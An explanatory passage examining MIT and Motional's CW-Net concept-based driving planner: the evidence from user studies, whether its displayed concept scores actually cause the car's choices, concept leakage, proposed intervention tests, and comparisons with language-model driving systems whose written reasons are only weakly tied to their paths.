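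The situation-awareness study, by The Rundown's account, used the manually driven public-road recordings. This creates a puzzle about what the participants were predicting.

Participants may have predicted what the car in the recording did next, which would mean they were predicting a human driver. Concept scores could still help, because "approaching stopped vehicle" draws attention to something that makes any competent driver brake. But this would test how well the display describes the road, and an accurate list of hazards from the perception system might help just as much. Participants could learn to expect sensible human braking without learning that the planner tends to stop for vehicles that aren't there.

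The other possibility is that CW-Net ran in the background and participants predicted the trajectory it would have chosen. This is much closer to the intended use, but it has the limits of an open-loop test. Phantom stops and long periods of being stuck, which produced the most interesting moments on the private sites, can't develop while a human controls the car.

A "surprising event" also means something different under each reading. It could be a sudden move by the human driver, or a moment when the planner's choice differed from the driver's. Only the second would show whether concepts help people anticipate the planner's mistakes, which is the benefit claimed in the headline of the MIT announcement.

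The recordings do have an advantage over the three road cases because they come from real traffic, where nobody had to arrange a cone or ask a cyclist to sway from side to side. With a person driving, the team could also collect scenes on public roads without putting anyone at risk from an experimental planner. Using manually driven recordings is a reasonable compromise for a study of whether people can read the display.

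### From a better mental model to a better takeover

No CW-Net study with participants measured crashes or takeover times. The online participants watched recordings, so they had no car to take over. The speed at which the safety driver switched self-driving on near the cyclist is a sign of her caution, but it doesn't show how quickly she could have taken over. The Rundown also notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

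Research on simpler driver-assistance systems gives some reason to doubt that drivers who understand the car will rescue it faster. AAA's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) describes a project by the American motoring organisation that tracked drivers' understanding of such systems over six months. In a simulator session at the end, drivers' scores for their mental models did not predict how they responded to unusual situations that the systems couldn't handle. AAA thinks the small sample was the likely reason, so the result doesn't show that mental models are irrelevant, but researchers do have to measure the response itself.

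The same project found that drivers differed in how well their confidence matched their knowledge. Those who started with good knowledge improved over the six months they used the car. Those who started with poor knowledge didn't improve, whether or not they were confident, and some understood the systems less well by the end.

This is an argument for a display like CW-Net's, which gives feedback that ordinary driving doesn't. A driver whose car stops correctly for a cyclist fifty times will conclude that it sees cyclists, even if the planner never took one into account. But a display could also make more people confident despite poor knowledge, because a percentage next to a familiar phrase looks authoritative. A driver who took the 2024 model's readings for "close" at face value would have been badly misinformed about how near other vehicles were. Researchers should therefore ask people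 how sure they are of each prediction and check whether the predictions they are surer of are right more often.

An experiment can test the link between understanding and performance more directly by giving people different mental models. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* describes a study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Researchers trained participants with varying experience of the technology to have either a strong or a weak mental model of it, then compared the two groups in a driving simulator. The foundation undertook the project because there was little research on how the quality of a mental model affects performance and safety. The same design would suit CW-Net well. One group could watch drives with the planner's concept scores and another could watch the same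 drives without them, and both could then encounter a cyclist whom the planner ignores.

Li, Gao and colleagues also tested explanations during takeovers in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*. They used a simulator to study Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions but a person must take over when alerted. The failures came from adversarial attacks, deliberate manipulations that make a driving system misread its surroundings. Some participants received explanations and others didn't, and all experienced the system at different levels of reliability. In the preliminary results, the benefit of explanations seemed to vary with the attack.

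If that pattern holds, an average over all failures would be a poor guide to CW-Net too, because the cone and the cyclist require very different responses from a driver. In the cone case, a score rises while the car brakes for no visible reason, and the driver may need to press the accelerator or wait. In the cyclist case, a score stays low while everything looks fine, and the driver needs to prepare to brake. An explanation might help greatly in one case and not at all in the other, and the cyclist case is much more dangerous.

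A good takeover test also needs to measure more than reaction time, because a driver who grabs the wheel in half a second may then brake hard in front of a lorry. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measured drivers' reaction times, their own opinion of how well they had taken over, and the objective quality of their driving afterwards. It tested them in nine simulated scenarios, which combined three levels of traffic with three tasks unrelated to driving.

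That study related the results to situation awareness and to spare capacity, the attention a driver has left over from what she is already doing. CW-Net's display might improve a driver's situation awareness by using up some of her spare capacity.

### The cost of looking at the display

According to The Rundown, the project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and says a commercial display must not distract the driver. Drivers aren't watching the road while they interpret the percentages.

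At 13 metres per second, or about 30 miles per hour, a car travels 26 metres while its driver looks at a screen for two seconds. Firm braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 17 metres. A driver who reads the concept scores before deciding to brake therefore needs at least 43 metres to stop, not counting the distance the car covers while she moves her foot. Reading the scores helps only if they warn her early enough to make up for the time she spends reading them.

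The explanations could help people predict the car in two ways. A concept might rise before the car does anything odd, warning the driver. Or the driver might read the display during quiet moments, learn how the planner behaves and use that knowledge later, when there is no time to look. The cyclist tests fit the second pattern, since the driver grew more cautious because of a better mental model and didn't need to glance at the display in an emergency.

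Online studies can hardly detect how much the display distracts drivers, because a participant at a computer has no mirrors to check and can safely study the percentages for as long as the recording allows. People might therefore do better with concept scores on a laptop and worse with them in traffic. Tracking where drivers look, as the Wisconsin researchers did, would show how much attention the display takes from the road, and giving drivers a second task would show how much mental capacity it uses. Neither MIT News nor The Rundown reports that the CW-Net studies measured workload.

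Test crews already include a support engineer in the car, who could watch the concept scores and speak up when something looks wrong. This would let the safety driver watch the road. It suits slow problems, such as a planner that keeps getting stuck, better than fast ones, because a spoken warning takes a second or two.

A simpler screen would help drivers who are alone. It could show one concept at a time, and only when its score changes sharply. But that design would have hidden the most important finding from the road tests, because the cyclist score never changed. To catch such a failure, software would have to compare the concept scores with the objects that perception detects, and alert the driver when, for example, perception has detected a cyclist ahead but "close to cyclist" stays near zero. The driver would then not need to remember which score should be high. This would require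 reliable concept scores, since drivers who get many false alerts soon learn to ignore them.

MIT News presents CW-Net as useful for passengers as well as drivers. Passengers are free to look at a screen, and a reason for an unexpected stop may reassure them. But a passenger who sees "close to cyclist" at 1 per cent while the car heads towards a cyclist has learned something accurate and alarming, and usually can't brake or steer. A study of passengers would need to measure anxiety as well as understanding, because an explanation could help passengers understand the car and still make them more anxious.

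## Whether the displayed concept is the reason for the car's action

CW-Net's causal faithfulness provides some guarantees about its explanations, but they cover much less than a driver will assume. When the car brakes and the display shows "approaching stopped vehicle" at 80 per cent, the driver will naturally take the label as the reason for the braking. The CW-Net team encourages this by describing the explanations as causally faithful, a property that Eoin Kenny says in MIT News "provides certain guarantees around the explanations".

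The team uses "causally faithful" to mean that the concept scores are the only input to the step that scores the trajectories. An engineer can check this from the code alone.

A causally faithful explanation can be wrong about the road. If the planner brakes on an empty street because its score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is high, the display correctly shows why the planner braked, even though there is no stopped vehicle. The Rundown makes this point about CW-Net's classification errors. The explanation can also be incomplete, since the display leaves out the rejected trajectories' scores and how much weight the reward layer gave each concept.

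To conclude that the car braked because of a stopped vehicle ahead, as far as the planner could tell, a driver needs four things to be true:

1. The reward layer receives only concept scores.
2. Each score measures what its name says.
3. The concept on the display made the difference to the planner's choice.
4. The car does what the planner chose.

CW-Net's design ensures only the wiring in point 1. The rest depends on what the network learned and on the car's other software.

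### What the wiring guarantees

In the full version of CW-Net, the reward layer R′ receives only concept scores. The parallel version doesn't guarantee this, and the team used it for the parked cars, one of the three road cases, so causal faithfulness doesn't apply to that case.

Mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the routes it takes, makes the guarantee more precise. Rountree and colleagues base their successor to CW-Net on it. The method splits the effect of a change in the input like this:

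$$\text{TE} = \text{DE} + \sum_j \text{IE}_j + \text{IE}_\mu$$

TE is the total effect on the output. DE is the direct effect, which bypasses the concepts. Each $\text{IE}_j$ is the indirect effect that passes through concept $j$, and $\text{IE}_\mu$ is the remainder from concepts acting together. DE is zero if the network's input can affect its output only through the concepts.

That fixes the sum of the other terms but not how much each concept contributes to it. When a bus stops ahead and the planner brakes, the same wiring could carry most of the effect through "approaching stopped vehicle" or through "right", depending on where training happened to put the useful information.

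The direct effect is also zero only for a given trajectory's score. The trajectory generator uses the scene too when it proposes candidates, so the scene can affect the planner's choice without passing through any concept. This happened in the case the team dropped from its results, where a fault in the generator caused the braking.

The guarantee applies to CW-Net, not to the planner it copies, which may make the same choices for different reasons. An engineer who plans to put the original planner back on the road can treat CW-Net's explanations as plausible hypotheses about that planner, but they may not describe how it actually decides.

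### Leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe leakage as models exploiting unintended information encoded in their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it using mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true label of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the correct output. The two forms are

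$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

The left inequality describes leakage between concepts. A pedestrian is slightly more likely when a cyclist is nearby, because both are common in city centres. If the score for "close to cyclist" predicts pedestrians better than the actual presence of a cyclist does, information about pedestrians has leaked into the score. The right inequality describes leakage about the task. If the cyclist score predicts braking better than the actual presence of a cyclist does, the score contains other information about when to brake.

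Leakage can make a concept's name almost irrelevant. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng compared trained concept layers with a random one, in which each "concept" is an arbitrary mixture of the numbers in the embedding. On photographs of birds, a random layer of 512 concepts identified 68.9 per cent of species correctly, even when the prediction for each species could depend on only five of them. Under the same limit, an established method with meaningful concepts scored 53.5 per cent, and their own method scored 75.8 per cent.

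They also proved why this works when the layers are linear, meaning that they only compute weighted sums. Let $d$ be the number of values in the embedding and $k$ the number of random concepts. A classifier built on the random concepts can imitate any linear classifier built on the embedding, with weights $w$, and its average squared error $E(k)$ satisfies

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \;\text{ for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \;\text{ for } k \ge d$$

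Here $\lambda_{\max}$ reflects how widely the embedding's values vary. If there are at least as many mixtures as values, the final layer can recover the values from the mixtures, much as one can solve $d$ equations for $d$ unknowns.

CW-Net has only eight or ten concepts, so this result doesn't explain its performance. If its embedding had 100 values, for example, ten random concepts would lower the limit on the error by just 10 per cent. But the team trained CW-Net's concept layer to help copy the planner, and a trained layer needs far fewer scores than a random one.

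It needs only one, because the original planner ranks the candidates by a single number, their score $r$. Suppose the concept layer gives "close to cyclist" a raw score of $6 + 0.1r$ whenever a cyclist is present and $-6 + 0.1r$ otherwise. With a cyclist present, a candidate with an $r$ of 3 gets 6.3 (99.8%) and one with an $r$ of −2 gets 5.8 (99.7%). R′ can then reproduce the planner's choice every time by picking the candidate with the highest cyclist score.

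This imaginary network perfectly recognises cyclists and copies the planner, and its wiring is causally faithful. Yet the jump in the score from −6 to 6 that indicates a cyclist doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same for every candidate in a scene. The choice depends entirely on small differences between the candidates' scores, which the driver can't see.

Nothing suggests that CW-Net learned anything so extreme, and some extra information in a score is harmless. Since the candidates differ mostly in speed, a score for "slow" that rises steadily as a candidate gets slower would help R′ rank them and would still measure slowness. But R′ also needs information about whether going slowly is right in this scene. In the 2024 preprint, CW-Net recognised many of its concepts poorly and still chose the planner's trajectory about 95 per cent of the time. The information about when to slow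 down must have reached R′ through some of the scores, so leakage is very likely. The published figures don't show which scores contain the leaked information.

### Attempts to remove leakage, and a defence of it

The most direct remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no answers, which researchers call hard concepts. According to *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), a human supervisor looking at graded scores can't know whether a concept scores highly because it is likely to be present or because the score encodes other information. Hard concepts stop the leak but perform worse, which the paper attributes to concept lists that leave out things the task requires and to concept predictors that are too inflexible. In CW-Net, hard concepts would also leave many candidate trajectories tied.

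Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each prediction can use. With five concepts per class on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, random concepts reached only 41.5 per cent accuracy, while their trained concepts reached 73.2 per cent, so the limit separated meaningful concepts from meaningless ones. The same limit would do little for CW-Net, which already has a short list of concepts and could pass all the extra information through a single concept's score.

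Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts has to ignore everything else. In one of his experiments, bird classifiers had labels for only 22 concepts. A model designed not to leak identified 47.6 per cent of species, while one with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3 per cent and recognised the 22 concepts almost as well.

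The leaky model also used the named concepts sensibly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the greatest weight in each model. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.3 of the five, while two non-leaky models trained from different starting points shared 4.5. He concludes that leakage is benign provided that the leaked information makes up for what the concepts omit and is separate from the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting a concept.

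The argument for needing leakage applies strongly to CW-Net, since eight or ten labels can't describe city traffic and a planner limited to them would be dangerous. But CW-Net doesn't meet the condition that leaked information be kept separate. Each concept is a single number, shown to the driver as a percentage, and that number also contains any leaked information.

Espinosa Zarlenga's results also raise a concern about CW-Net, which passes on raw scores and trains both layers together. When networks of this kind had an incomplete concept list, correcting their concepts barely improved their answers. The problem disappeared when he added a penalty for wrong answers given with all the correct concepts filled in.

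CW-Net can't simply adopt that penalty, because its labels appear to describe scenes and would give every candidate trajectory the same scores. The team would need to label each trajectory or add a channel for information that no concept covers. Engineers could then measure how much each decision depended on the extra channel, and so how much the named concepts left unexplained.

### When the concept is wrong

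The team answers complaints about inaccurate concept scores by arguing that a faithful explanation should expose a mistaken perception. If the planner treats an empty stretch of road as a queue of stopped traffic, the display should show "approaching stopped vehicle". A display that described the road correctly would hide the planner's error from the people who need to find it.

In principle, a wrong concept score can help with debugging if it reflects a mistake in how the planner represented the scene. A concept classifier that worked separately from the planner would be a poor tool for finding such mistakes, however accurate it was. But a high score on an empty road could come from a planner mistake, from leakage, or from a chosen trajectory that brakes hard. Hard braking may explain the case that the team dropped. If we treat every wrong score as a mistake by the planner, no score could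 ever be evidence against CW-Net.

The team acknowledges that CW-Net can't explain why it registers a concept as present. Its explanations run from the concept score to the trajectory and don't identify the object, road shape or resemblance to training data that produced the score. In the traffic cone example, the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" was high with and without the cone, and the display didn't show what at that location was raising it.

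Engineers could partly fill this gap by deleting objects from a recorded scene one at a time to see which deletion lowers the score. If none does, the map, the route or the car's own motion is the likely cause.

### Whether the displayed concept made the difference

Several concepts can have high scores at once, and some may not influence the car's action. Rountree and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system whose "passenger pickup" concept is active but doesn't affect what the car does. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish such a concept from the one that determined the action.

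Which concept explains a choice also depends on which options are compared. In the earlier toy example, where the reward was STOPPED × (2 × ASV − 1), the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) was 0.8 for both candidates, so the entire 0.48 gap in reward between stopping and continuing came from the difference in STOPPED. Telling a driver that the planner chose to stop because stopping had a higher STOPPED score would not help them.

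On an open road where ASV is 0.1, the same rule makes the car continue, so the difference in ASV explains why the car stopped in the first scene but not on the open road. A driver who asks why the car stopped *here* usually has this comparison in mind. The display provides neither comparison, because it shows the scores of one trajectory in one scene.

Software could make the second comparison while the car drives. At each planning step, it could lower each high concept score in turn, rerank the candidates with R′ and display only the concepts whose removal changes the choice. With ten concepts and 146 candidates, this takes at most 1,460 extra evaluations of a small layer. The display could then read "would continue without: approaching stopped vehicle", which is closer to a reason than a percentage is.

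This method can give the wrong result when a scene contains two good reasons to stop. If a pedestrian is crossing in front of a stopped lorry, removing either concept alone may leave the car stopped, and the software would wrongly report that neither mattered. It would also have to test removing concepts in pairs, and ten concepts make 45 pairs.

Showing only the few strongest concepts would be a worse shortcut. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five most heavily weighted concepts for each class in three earlier bird classifiers, and 49, 81 or 98 per cent of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. The five strongest concepts therefore couldn't account for many of the original decisions, though each of these models had many more concepts than CW-Net.

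### Whether the car does what the planner chose

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking, "and it can tell you what that concept was". The cyclist tests contradict this, because no concept triggered the braking in those tests. On the same page, Tomov attributes that braking to a safety backup system.

Tomov may have meant only braking that the planner chose, as his preceding sentence, about the car's "final decision-making system", suggests. Even then, the statement is too strong, because when a faulty generator proposes only trajectories that brake, the concepts decide only which of them the car follows.

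When CW-Net's full version is driving, the concept scores determine how the planner ranks the available trajectories. The scores don't necessarily explain the car's action, but they are still useful. In the cyclist tests, the explanation was valuable because it described the planner rather than the car. A message such as "stopping for cyclist" would have explained the car's behaviour correctly but left the driver confident in a planner that was ignoring the cyclist.

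The driver needs to know which system is in control. The software can detect when the car departs sharply from the planner's trajectory, and the display could then replace the concept scores with a notice that the safeguards have taken over. Otherwise, the driver will try to explain an emergency stop using scores that played no part in it.

### Changing one score inside the network

The most useful test of CW-Net's explanations would be to change one concept score and see whether the planner's choice changes as the concept's name implies. Engineers could do this with recorded scenes, without driving a car. They would run the planner up to the concept layer, raise the score for "approaching stopped vehicle", and have R′ rank the candidates again. If the name is accurate, the planner should choose to brake harder. In a scene where the car is behind a stopped vehicle, lowering the score should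 make the planner more likely to continue. Espinosa Zarlenga treats such interventions as the practical test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

The result depends on how the engineers change the score. If they set it to one fixed value for every candidate, they also erase any leaked differences between candidates. In the imaginary network where the planner's ranking was hidden in the cyclist score, this would disrupt the choice and make the cyclist concept look decisive. If they add or subtract the same amount for every candidate, they preserve those differences but miss concepts that affect the choice through them. For example, if R′ simply subtracts the "close to cyclist" score, which is 0.9 for continuing and 0.2 for stopping, lowering both scores by 0.2 leaves the gap at 0.7 and the car still stops.

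Borrowing scores from another recorded scene avoids both problems. The engineers could take the "close to cyclist" scores from a similar scene without a cyclist, matching each candidate with one of similar acceleration. The planner should then behave more as if the road were clear. As a control, they could take the scores from a scene that also has a cyclist but differs in some other way, such as having a lorry stopped ahead. This should barely change the planner's behaviour. If the planner brakes as if the lorry were there, information about the lorry has leaked into the cyclist score.

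Rountree and colleagues ran a test much like this control on CW-Net's architecture, but with the simulated aircraft and the racing game. They compared situations whose labels differed in one respect, such as climbing or diving while the aircraft's nose pointed ahead of its target. They mixed concept scores from the two situations and measured how much each swapped score changed the controls. Swapping the score of a concept absent from both situations should have had almost no effect.

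In CW-Net, an absent concept had as much effect as a present one. In the aircraft task, two of the four concepts are present at any time, and together they accounted for 50.0 per cent of the effect. In the racing game, one of the three is present, and it accounted for 33.1 per cent. These are the figures one would expect if the effect were spread over the concepts at random. When the road changed from straight to a right-hand bend, the score for "left" changed the controls roughly as much as the scores for "straight" and "right" together. Yet CW-Net recognised the concepts with at least 90 per cent accuracy in both tasks.

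| | Aircraft: effect of present concepts | Aircraft: control error | Racing: effect of present concepts | Racing: control error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 0.122 | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| CW-Net with causal training | 51.7% | 0.233 | 37.2% | 0.0276 |
| Successor without causal training | 88.1% | 0.124 | 87.5% | 0.0419 |
| Successor with causal training | 94.5% | 0.125 | 89.8% | 0.0419 |

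The measure is somewhat unfair to CW-Net. Raw scores for "left" of −2 on a straight road and −8 on a right-hand bend are both correct, and the difference between them is reasonable evidence about the road, but the measure counts its effect as coming from an absent concept. The successor has an advantage because it is designed to push absent concepts towards zero. These networks also set the controls directly instead of ranking candidates. Still, CW-Net recognised its concepts much better in these small tasks than it did in city driving in 2024, so there is little reason to expect the driving scores to be purer.

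The "causal training" in the table adds penalties for violating three conditions. *Necessity* means that replacing an absent concept with a version that marks it as present shouldn't change the output. *Sufficiency* means that the present concepts should reproduce the expert's output without the others. *Independence* means that the concepts' separate contributions should add up to the total. Another optional penalty prevents one present concept from producing the whole output alone.

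These penalties hardly helped CW-Net's own architecture and made its control less accurate. Most of the improvement comes from the successor's architecture. In the racing game, that architecture's control error was 28 times CW-Net's, although both networks completed the task. A variant that represents each concept with 16 numbers lowered the error to 0.0025, but its present concept accounted for only 75.3 per cent of the effect.

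Independence would also be awkward for Motional's planner. As the toy example showed, a concept whose score is simply added to the others can affect the choice only if that score differs between candidates.

Rountree and colleagues also added a placebo, an extra concept that should have been irrelevant to the task. In a version of the successor without causal training, the placebo carried 98.2 per cent of the effect in the aircraft task, even though the network recognised the real concepts with accuracies of 95.7 and 99.4 per cent. Causal training reduced the placebo's share to 28.2 per cent, which is still large for an irrelevant concept. Motional could run the same test on its planner by training a copy of CW-Net with one extra label, such as whether the recording comes from an even-numbered minute. If R′ relied heavily on that label's score, the names of the other concepts would be poor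 evidence of what their scores contain.

The 2024 preprint doesn't report a test that changes concept scores inside the driving planner, and neither MIT's nor Motional's announcement of the Nature paper mentions one. Rountree and colleagues, including Julie Shah, cite the Nature version and place CW-Net among methods that "typically lack formal causal analysis".

The traffic cone stop would be a good first test if Motional kept the planner's data from that run. Engineers could take the moment when braking began, replace the scores for "approaching stopped vehicle" with those from a similar stretch of open road, and let R′ choose again. If the planner then chose to drive on, the concept score caused the stop, as the team believes. If it still braked even though a suitable trajectory for driving on was available, something other than that score caused the stop.

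## How concept scores compare with written explanations and automatically found concepts

When the test car stopped beside the traffic cone, CW-Net displayed "approaching stopped vehicle" with a percentage. Other methods could have given the driver different reasons for the same stop. A newer kind of driving model would have written a sentence, perhaps "Stop because a traffic cone blocks the lane". A third method would have searched the planner's embeddings for patterns that were active at that spot and then named them.

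### Models that write a reason and then a path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and produces driving actions, often with a written explanation. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, divides these systems into those that use a single model to turn sensor data into actions and those in which a language model gives high-level guidance to a separate, faster driving module.

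NVIDIA's model Alpamayo-R1 writes its reason before it produces a path. As *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes it, a language model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and writes a short reasoning trace. A second network, the trajectory decoder, then starts from random numbers and turns them into a path in small steps:

$$a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1\, v(a_t, o, \text{Reason})$$

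Here $a$ is a list of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, one pair for each tenth of a second. The symbol $o$ stands for the images and recent motion, Reason is the written trace, and $v$ is the network's estimate of how the list should change. After ten steps, $t$ has gone from 0 to 1 and the list describes a drivable path. The whole process took 99 milliseconds in NVIDIA's road tests.

Motional's planner would have compared a path that stops beside the cone with more than a hundred others. Alpamayo-R1 generates the stopping path without scoring alternatives. Its decoder receives information from both the images and the text, whereas CW-Net's reward layer receives only concept scores. The cone's image can therefore affect Alpamayo-R1's path whatever the sentence is about.

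### What a sentence can express

If CW-Net's list of concepts has no entry for cones, its display can't show them. Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of scene, even if every answer is right. A language model has no such limit, and it can also connect facts, as in "Stop before the cones because the lane is closed and a lorry is passing on the left." CW-Net could at best show a high percentage for each of those facts, and the driver would have to work out that the lorry matters only because the lane is closed.

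NVIDIA designed its training data so that annotators choose from a fixed list of 15 driving decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes, but can name any cause. They first watch the two seconds before a decision and note what might influence it. They then watch the next six seconds, identify the decision and write a sentence that explains it using the causes they noted. This order prevents them from explaining a stop by something that appeared after the car began to brake. One category of clips covers construction objects, and the moment of decision in these clips is set half a second before the car slows or moves aside for them.

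Earlier datasets were labelled less carefully. One label that *Alpamayo-R1* criticises gives construction cones and a digger ahead as the reason a car keeps its speed and goes straight. A model trained on such labels learns to mention cones without learning how they affect driving.

The better labels came with better driving. On difficult cases, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. NVIDIA also expects that other software could check the text while the car drives. An engineer could also search a month of recordings for every stop the model attributed to a cone.

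### Whether the written reason moved the car

Tomov contrasts CW-Net with natural-language explanations, which he says are "understandable but may not be accurate". Tests from autumn 2026 support his concern.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four driving models and had each model produce a new path from the edited text, while keeping the images the same. In the cone scene, they might replace "stop for the cone" with "the path ahead is clear, so proceed". If the text steers the car, the path should change a great deal.

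Any change of wording might disturb a network slightly, so they also measured how far the path moved when the text was only paraphrased, and subtracted that:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

$D$ is the distance between two paths, and $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path that follows from the model's original text. In an invented example, if reversing the decision moves the path by 0.6 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4, the change of meaning accounts for only 0.2 metres. For scale, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved.

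Changing the meaning of the written explanations moved the paths much less than blanking the cameras did. This held across different designs and test datasets. It held both for Alpamayo-1.5, which had reinforcement learning after supervised training, and for the tested version of Alpamayo-R1, which had only supervised training. In ORION, another of the four models, the planner receives an embedding from the language model instead of the written words.

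Blanking the cameras is such a drastic change that almost any edit to the text would have a small effect by comparison. A model can also be right to ignore a false sentence. If the images show a cone in the lane and the text has been altered to "the path is clear", a safe model should stop anyway. But if the model would have stopped without its written explanation, a driver who takes that explanation as the reason for the stop is still mistaken.

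The second test resembles what the CW-Net crew did when they took the real cone away. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason from the camera images, then let the model write a new text and plan a new path. They prepared 425 such cases for three models and discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. For a car that stops and names a cone, the test has four possible results:

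| New text | New path | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cone | Drives on | The cone affected both the text and the path |
| No cone | Still stops | The text followed the images, but something else caused the stop |
| Still a cone | Drives on | The cone affected the path, but the text didn't follow the images |
| Still a cone | Still stops | Neither depended on the cone |

The second result would be the most misleading on the road. The sentence about the cone would be true of the scene and match what the car did, and the safety driver at the test site would have found it convincing because he or she already believed it. Manalu and colleagues conclude from the two tests that the models' reasoning is "weakly coupled" to their driving.

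*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which objects matter to the car's driving. It calls an object "active" if removing it would change what the car is doing, "dormant" if it could soon become active, and a "distractor" if it is visible but irrelevant. The cone on the test site wasn't active, because the car stopped with or without it. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of these questions correctly. Guessing would score about 46 per cent, because most questions were yes-or-no and the rest had four options. Four models scored below that. General-purpose models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower after developers adapted them for driving.

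Models that answered questions well did not plan better paths when Chembu and colleagues changed the scene's premises, for instance by supposing a light had been red. Most models either overreacted or kept to nearly the same path. The benchmark includes only ten driving models, so a correlation between answer quality and path quality would need to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance, and a moderate correlation could go undetected.

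Developers are trying to strengthen the link between text and path through training. NVIDIA rewarded agreement between the two, which raised its measure of consistency by 37 per cent. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward for text that makes a model more confident in its own trajectory than it would be with no text or with text implying a different manoeuvre. Both methods should make the stated decision more reliable. They do less for the stated reason, because text that names the right manoeuvre can earn the reward even if the reason is wrong. For example, "stop for the cone" and "stop for the vehicle ahead" support a stopping path equally well.

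Writing out reasoning also takes time, so some developers move it into the network's hidden states, where a driver can't read it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, raises the question of how to verify that this keeps the benefits of written reasoning.

CW-Net ties decisions to explanations more closely by design, because its reward layer can respond to the cone only through the concept scores. But written explanations have been tested more thoroughly than CW-Net has in city driving, and they did poorly when researchers edited the sentence to see whether the decision changed. The equivalent test for CW-Net would be to change a concept score, and no such test has been reported for city driving.

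### Letting the network supply the concepts

The method that MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan announced in March 2026 keeps the concept bottleneck but doesn't need experts to list the concepts. Antonio De Santis and his co-authors instead extract the concepts that a trained vision model has already learned.

They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few active features chosen from a large set. In its standard form, it computes

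$$z = \max(0, We + b), \qquad \hat{e} = Vz$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $z$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{e}$ is the reconstruction. Training makes $\hat{e}$ close to $e$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Because only a few features may be active at once, each one tends to correspond to a recognisable pattern.

A language model that can process images then describes each feature in plain words and marks which training images contain it. The researchers use these labels to train a concept layer, insert it into the original model and make the model predict from the concepts alone, using at most five per prediction. The method was more accurate than other concept bottleneck models on bird species and skin lesions.

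Finding concepts automatically could fix the mismatch between labels such as "close" and the categories Motional's planner uses. An extracted feature would match a distinction the planner makes, such as a short gap to the vehicle in front. At the cone, the method might find a narrower pattern than "approaching stopped vehicle", perhaps a stretch of road where cars in the training data often queued. Engineers would then have a more specific possible cause to investigate.

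The naming step could also repeat the driver's mistake. If a feature responds to the shape of the road, but most of the images in which it is active happen to show cones, a language model would reasonably call it "traffic cone". The planner would then stop at the same spot while the display gave the cone as the reason, and only removing the cone would reveal that the name was wrong. The language model would also need camera frames matched to the planner's scenes, because the planner receives a list of objects rather than images.

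Cyclists are a bigger problem because the planner had no cyclist inputs. The method would probably have found no cyclist feature, so the display would have had no cyclist entry. CW-Net's low score for "close to cyclist" made the driver suspicious, and that score existed because people had put the concept on the list without knowing whether the planner used it. A list taken from the network can't show what the network is missing, so a short list of things that any planner must respond to is worth keeping for safety drivers, even if engineers add extracted concepts to it.

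Limiting each prediction to five concepts would shorten CW-Net's display but, like the similar limit Srivastava and colleagues used, would do little to reduce leakage in such a short list. De Santis acknowledges that leakage remains a problem and that black-box models are still more accurate. His team may add more bottleneck layers to reduce the leakage. The bird and skin-lesion tasks also don't test whether a model can rank many paths through one scene, as a planner must. An extracted feature that describes only the road has the same value for every path, so it presents the same difficulty as a hand-labelled concept.

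MIT News reports that the CW-Net researchers could extend their method to more concepts. Extracting concepts automatically would make that easier, but the set of concepts would change whenever Motional retrained the planner. A driver who had learned to interpret the old readings would then have to start again.

### Motional's dataset of written reasons

Motional's open dataset nuReasoning pairs rare driving situations with written reasons. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles and Motional, describe it in *nuReasoning*. The dataset contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. A clip qualifies only if something unusual changed how the recorded car drove, so a cone on the pavement that the car passed normally would not count. Roadworks make up a large share of the clips.

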